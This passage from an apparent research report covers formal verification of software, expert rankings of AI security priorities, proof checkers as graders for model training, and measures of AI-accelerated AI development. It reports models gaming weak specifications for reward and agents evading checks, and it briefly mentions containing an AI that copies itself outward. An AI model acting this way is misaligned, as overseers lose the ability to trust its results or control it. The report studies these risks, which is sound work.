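| Proving full correctness | every departure from the specification | mistakes in the specification and in the proof's assumptions |

The main alternative to proof is rewriting software in a memory-safe language. Suppose a C program has 100 serious vulnerabilities, of which 70 are memory-safety bugs, the commonly quoted share. If a rewrite in Rust removes 95% of those 70, three or four remain, along with the 30 of other kinds. Proving the new program memory-safe would remove only those last three or four. Removing the other 30 would require proving properties such as correct login checks, which are harder to specify.

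Rewriting code in a memory-safe language brings most of the benefit, so where a rewrite is possible, it makes sense to save proof for properties that the language does not guarantee. A proof of memory safety is more useful for C code that is too difficult or expensive to replace. The flaws that remain after a rewrite still matter, but a defender with a limited budget would usually do better to rewrite ten programs than to verify one.

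The Y2K comparison also fits rewriting better than it fits proof. Programmers in the 1990s knew what was wrong with two-digit years and what a correct program would do. Memory safety is similar because one rule covers every program. Most other security properties differ between programs, so someone has to work them out for each one.

Rewriting is also risky, because new code has not had decades of use and testing, and a programmer or AI agent may misunderstand why the old code did something odd. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) suggests tools that would prove that an AI's rewrite behaves like the original. The old program would serve as the specification, much as the slow version of lean-zip does for the fast one. The proof would have to exclude the inputs that made the old program overflow, and the new program would keep any faulty login check from the old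 one.

### Ninth in importance

Gekker and colleagues consulted more than 20 AI security experts from companies, governments and civil society for their July 2026 agenda. Formal verification ranked ninth in importance and outside the top ten for cost-effectiveness. Research on getting AI to write more secure code ranked fifth in importance.

The ranking covers a narrower subject than ARIA's programme. The experts scored research on proving that an AI system working against its developers cannot take specific actions, such as copying itself to outside computers. One proposal in the chapter on verification is a network with a proven limit on how much data an AI agent can send out. An expert could give this research a low score and still think power companies need verified software.

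The agenda calculates cost-effectiveness as

importance / (effort × (existing projects + 1))

| Priority | Importance | Cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| National strategy to deter theft and sabotage of AI | 46.89 | 0.18 |
| AI that writes more secure code | 41.00 | 0.12 |
| Formal verification | 35.20 | 0.03 |
| Public collection of AI security resources | 8.75 | 2.29 |

The formula favors easy work that nobody else is doing. It ranks a collection of documents and training materials first, although the experts considered it much less important than verification. Dividing by the number of existing projects also assumes that each new project in a busy field adds less. That may be wrong for verification, where one team's tools and specifications can make the next team's work easier.

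The importance scores are also imprecise, because at most 14 experts rated each priority from 1 to 5, and the researchers converted a 4 to 10 points and a 5 to 100. If one expert had given verification a 5 instead of a 4, its average would have risen by at least 6.4 points, moving it from ninth place to fifth or higher. The result is fair evidence that experts consider verification important and difficult, but it does little to show that verification matters less than secure code generation.

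### Who else pays, and who profits

DARPA has funded both proof, through HACMS, and automatic repair, through the AI Cyber Challenge. A government that cannot tell which will work better has good reason to fund both.

Philanthropic funders are considering the field too. One formal-methods researcher who has advised them warns against paying a few companies to generate verified replacements for popular programs, because the AI agents writing them would not know what the old programs were for. The researcher recommends training specialists in many countries and lending them to companies and city governments, paying for specifications that many systems can share, and offering rewards for finding soundness bugs in proof tools. Training specialists would address a shortage that ARIA's call does little about, since each blue team needs people who understand security, proof and AI. ARIA also normally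 requires most of the work to take place in Britain, although banks and hospitals everywhere run vulnerable software.

Many of the people who recommend verification also sell it. AdaCore, whose SPARK tools Philipp's agents used, is extending its business to Rust. Barker (2026) reports in *AdaCore and CMU Researchers Announce Collaboration around Formal Verification of Rust* that the company is working on Verus with researchers at Carnegie Mellon University. Everett Smith, who co-wrote the July agenda, co-founded Watertight AI, which sells tools for overseeing AI agents. The agenda discloses that its recommendation on formal verification could expand the company's market. Smith's conflict of interest probably had little effect, because reviewers without a financial interest checked the agenda for bias and the ranking came from the consulted experts.

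ARIA's blue teams will have a similar interest, since they may sell what they build. Anyone will be able to inspect their specifications and proofs, but few buyers have the skill. Most would learn more from the red team's reports, which ARIA wants to be clear enough to serve as an outside record of how each system held up under attack.

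## Proof checkers as teachers: the link to self-improvement

The proof tools that ARIA funds to protect power companies could also help train AI models. A proof checker can grade a model's work without human help, and the model can use those grades to improve with practice. Verification may therefore speed up AI development as well as protect software.

### Three things called self-improvement

People use "self-improvement" for three kinds of progress that leave people with very different amounts to do.

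| What improves | How | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| AI development as a whole | AI models write code and run experiments for the people who build the next model | choose the goals and judge the results |
| One model's skill | the model trains on problems that AI has written | design the training and supply the grader |
| A system's own design | the system rewrites itself or builds its successor | little or nothing |

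Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) uses "recursive self-improvement" only for a system that designs and develops its successor without people, and says no such system exists yet. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who heads Google DeepMind, used the phrase more loosely in November. He meant AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Google was therefore not claiming to have built a system that meets Anthropic's definition.

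Proof checkers matter most for models that train on problems written by AI.

### Why a proof checker makes a good teacher

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the model more likely to repeat whatever scored well. This includes bad attempts that the grader wrongly accepts. Suppose the model writes 1,000 programs, of which 50 are correct, and the grader accepts those 50 and 2% of the rest. It has then accepted 19 bad programs, so more than a quarter of the programs the model learns from are wrong. In the next round, the model will probably write more programs like those 19.

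People are too slow to grade the many programs a model submits, and tests check only some inputs. A proof checker without soundness bugs never accepts a program that violates its specification, however many programs it checks. It also doesn't need a reference solution, so it can grade a solution to a problem that nobody has solved before.

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to play chess better than any human by playing against itself, with the rules of the game determining who won. Proof checkers provide similar feedback in mathematics by checking whether each proof is valid. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) recounts how the Chinese model DeepSeek-Prover learned to write proofs using feedback from Lean's checker. Training models to verify programs is harder, because there is far less verified code than verified mathematics to learn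 from, and someone has to specify what each program should do.

### A model that sets its own problems

*Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) tried this with Verus, the tool for verifying Rust programs. A proposer model writes specifications, and a solver model writes a program and a proof for each. Verus then accepts or rejects the result.

In each round, the solver makes ten attempts at every specification. The researchers train the solver only on accepted solutions, keeping at most one per problem. The solver's success rate also shows how hard each problem was. A problem is easy if at least 80% of attempts succeed, medium if 20% to 80% do, hard if fewer than 20% do, and impossible if none do. The proposer sees twelve problems with these labels and writes new ones at each level for the next round.

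The researchers did not penalize the solver for rejected attempts because Verus, like other automatic provers, rejects some correct programs. Penalties would therefore teach the solver to avoid some right answers.

The experiment was small. The solver model had about 3 billion parameters, and the main run took around 24 hours on one machine with eight graphics processors. People wrote the problems that the first round was based on, but the solver never trained on a human solution.

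The table shows how often each method solved a problem on the first attempt. "Prompting" means AlphaVerus, an earlier method that gives a model 50 worked examples without training it. "No new problems" means the same training without a proposer.

| Test | Starting problems | Prompting | No new problems | Propose, Solve, Verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny2Verus (274 problems) | same test | 24.1% | 34.5% | 65.6% |
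| MBPP (78) | same test | 6.5% | 3.8% | 36.8% |
| HumanEval (85) | same test | 7.2% | 5.6% | 19.1% |
| MBPP | Dafny2Verus | 6.5% | 11.0% | 25.3% |
| HumanEval | Dafny2Verus | 7.2% | 11.0% | 16.2% |

The study's headline gain of "up to 9.6x" is the rise from 3.8% to 36.8% on MBPP, a set of short programming problems. This is the comparison that makes the gain look largest, because 3.8% is lower than the score from prompting with no training. The 36.8% is 5.7 times the score from prompting. When the solver practiced on one set of problems and was tested on another, the proposer's new problems made it 1.5 to 2.3 times as successful.

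The solver practiced on the test's own problems, but it had only the specifications, not the answers. Anyone who wants a verified program has to supply a specification anyway, and could let a model practice on it first.

### What happened without the checker

Wilf and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time. The success rates below are averages over the three tests and over one, five and ten attempts per problem.

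| Version | Average success | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|
| Complete method | 43.3% | |
| No difficulty labels | 40.9% | 6% |
| Same example problems in every round | 38.7% | 11% |
| Training on all solutions, right or wrong | 27.9% | 36% |

The checker mattered most. Without it, the solver's first-attempt success rate on MBPP fell from 25.3% to 11.3%, almost exactly its rate with no new problems. The extra problems therefore helped little without a checker to grade the answers.

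Showing the proposer different examples in each round helped because it made the proposer's output less repetitive. The difficulty labels helped less, probably because the proposer could control difficulty only roughly. The solver succeeded in 55% of its attempts at problems meant to be easy and 36% at those meant to be hard. Verus also filtered out the proposer's invalid specifications, which were more than half of the total, before they reached the solver. This roughly halved the computing needed but did not improve the results.

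More practice brought further gains, but each gain required more new problems than the last. On MBPP, writing 32 times as many problems per round doubled first-attempt success, from 22% to 44%. Updating the solver more often raised success without adding problems. With 1,000 new problems in total, five rounds instead of one raised success on Dafny2Verus from 21% to 42%.

### Rewards for loose specifications

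Models can exploit the checker's signal if the specification is unsound, although Wilf and colleagues describe the signal as impossible to exploit. For an MIT thesis, Tan trained models to write programs in the verification language Dafny and rewarded them when the verifier accepted the result. The average reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but the models had learned to satisfy weak specifications without solving the intended problems. Tan then removed the weak tasks and let the models revise their answers using the verifier's feedback. On the cleaner tasks, the pass rate rose from 9.7% to 31.1%, a smaller but more meaningful gain.

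Philipp's agents evaded checks while working on particular tasks. Training that rewards evasion is worse, because it can make it a habit.

The danger is probably greater when a model also writes the specifications. The filter in Propose, Solve, Verify checks whether a specification is well formed, but not whether anyone would want a program that meets it. Even the example Wilf and colleagues use to explain specifications requires, as they describe it, only that the output list be sorted, so a program that always returns an empty list would pass.

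The specifications in the three tests come from human-written problems, which reduces the risk. But Verus graded these tests too, so it is impossible to tell from the scores how much of the gain came from exploiting loose specifications. All three tests also consist of short Verus problems, so they provide little evidence about larger programs. Tan built a harder test from the verification of curve25519-dalek, and early results on it were weak.

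### A compiler that compiles itself

Adam Chlipala argues that proof can make the search for better programs faster and safer. A proof checker can evaluate a new program almost at once, for every situation the specification covers, whereas natural selection takes an animal's whole lifetime to evaluate it and tests it only in the situations it encounters.

CryptOpt, a tool that Chlipala helped build, searches for faster cryptographic code by making small changes to a program, such as reordering its instructions, timing each version on the processor that will run it, and keeping the fastest. A checker that has itself been proved correct then confirms that the final version computes the same function as the original. Some of the resulting programs set speed records on particular hardware. Chlipala suggests that an AI model could propose the changes instead. Nobody would have to trust the model,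 because the checker would reject any change that made the program wrong.

His main example of safe self-improvement is a verified compiler. Suppose someone has proved that, for every program p, the compiler's translation C₀(p) behaves exactly like p. A compiler is also a program, so it can translate itself:

C₁ = C₀(C₀)

By the theorem, C₁ behaves like C₀, so it also translates every program correctly. C₁ can then translate itself to produce C₂, and so on. Each version may run faster than the one before, and all are correct without new proofs. But if someone rewrote the compiler's source code, the new version would need its own proof.

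The theorem also rules out a well-known kind of sabotage. In 1984 Ken Thompson described how a compiler could secretly add a backdoor to another program and pass this behavior on to later versions of itself, with no trace in the source code. Such a compiler does not preserve the behavior of the programs it translates, so nobody could prove the theorem about it.

CakeML, a verified compiler, can already compile itself. To study self-improvement safely, Chlipala proposes the harder project of building a verified compiler that improves itself by searching through huge numbers of candidate programs in parallel. He warns that proving its output correct would not be enough, because a compiler that serves many customers could reveal one customer's secret code to another through its choice between two correct translations, or through the time it takes.

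The argument works well for compilers because people agree on what a correct compiler does, but it is much harder to apply to AI models. Chlipala is optimistic, but he considers defining correctness or safety for a powerful AI agent an unsolved problem. In Propose, Solve, Verify, the proofs are about the programs that the solver writes, not the solver itself, which changes in every round. The method therefore makes a model more capable without guaranteeing that any of its properties stay the same.

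### Could funding proof tools hasten AI development?

Chlipala presents faster search as an advantage, but it is a drawback for anyone who thinks AI is already advancing too quickly. Compilers produce the code that runs AI training, so better compilers make training cheaper. Good specifications give models more problems to practice on. Skill at attacks also tends to come with general coding skill, so a model that learns to prove programs correct may get better at breaking into them.

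Wilf and colleagues acknowledge part of this concern, writing that their work could help bring about self-improving models and that this raises ethical concerns, though they do not say which. They also see a benefit in models learning to reason without costly human examples, which usually only rich organizations can collect. Their funders include DARPA, which also paid for HACMS and so has supported proof both as a defense and as a way of training AI.

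The worry is most convincing for large public collections of specifications and graded problems, which any AI developer can use for training. It is weaker for ARIA's eight projects, whose published proofs will probably add little to what developers already have. Large AI companies already train models with proof checkers, so cutting public funding for verified software would probably slow them very little. The cuts would also deprive defenders of tools they need.

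### Judgment that no checker grades

Better graders can speed up AI research only where the work can be graded. Anthropic found that Claude does best when someone else has set the goal and the measure of success. In one test, each new model has to speed up the code that trains a small AI model, and the code must still pass the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic cautions that the 52-fold speedup depends on how much room for improvement the starting code left, and that training in practice has not sped up by that much.

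Claude has also done AI safety research on whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The score was the percentage of the performance gap closed between the weak supervisor and the strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. A group of Claude agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours, at a computing cost of about $18,000. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

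Choosing what to try next is harder to grade. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had gone off course, then had several models propose a next step. Another Claude model, which could see how each session ended, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time. In 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time. The models can therefore often correct a researcher's mistakes, but they are not yet better than researchers at choosing the next step overall.

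A proof checker could not have graded this test, because nobody knows how to specify in advance what makes a research direction good. Anthropic replies that great new ideas are rare in AI and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. It also thinks research judgment may be another skill that models lack at first and later acquire. Both points are plausible, but there is still little evidence for the second.

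### Eight times the code, twice the progress

Estimates of how much AI speeds up AI development vary with what they measure.

| Measure | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per Anthropic engineer per day | second quarter of 2026, compared with 2024 | 8 times as much |
| Output, as estimated by Anthropic's research staff | March 2026, compared with having no AI | about 4 times as much |
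| Progress in the abilities of Anthropic's models | since October 2025, compared with the 19 months before | about twice as fast |
| Google's AI research from start to finish | October 2026 report | no significant acceleration |

Anthropic says the first figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the number of lines of code and not their quality. The second figure is the median answer from 130 employees, and Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower, since developers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. By May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged.

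The third figure comes from outside the company. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the evaluation group METR estimated that progress was 1.3 to 3 times as fast as before, and that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. Few people can check this estimate because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

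It makes sense that progress has sped up less than coding. If AI takes over three-quarters of the time people spend developing a model, and works ten times as fast as they do, the whole job takes 0.25 + 0.75/10 = 0.325 of the original time, which makes it about three times as fast. Even if AI did its share instantly, the job would be only four times as fast. Anthropic has already met this problem, because people cannot review code as quickly as Claude writes it. A shortage of computing power could also limit the speedup.

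Google's statements seem to conflict. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (Google, 2026), published in October, found that AI was automating parts of AI research, but that people remained involved and there was no significant acceleration overall. In late November, Kavukcuoglu told the *Financial Times* that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the company's recent gains and faster releases. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) notes that Google had released four versions of Gemini 4 in five weeks, but that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the process runs without people.

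Both statements could be true. AI may have helped a great deal with particular tasks, such as debugging, without yet measurably speeding up the whole process. Four releases in five weeks are also weak evidence of faster research, since a company can develop several versions of a model in parallel. Google also had a different reason to make each statement. A safety report is more reassuring if it finds no acceleration, while an executive promoting new models has reason to stress rapid progress.

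Mowshowitz writes that a simple extrapolation from METR's findings would put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, though he acknowledges that the estimates could be wrong or progress could hit a bottleneck. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* covered the skeptical response to Anthropic's June account, and Naam (2026) argued the skeptical case in September in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*. The extrapolation assumes that AI will take over the remaining human work about as quickly as it took over coding. Much of that work is judgment, and nobody has yet built a grader for judgment that is as reliable as a proof checker.
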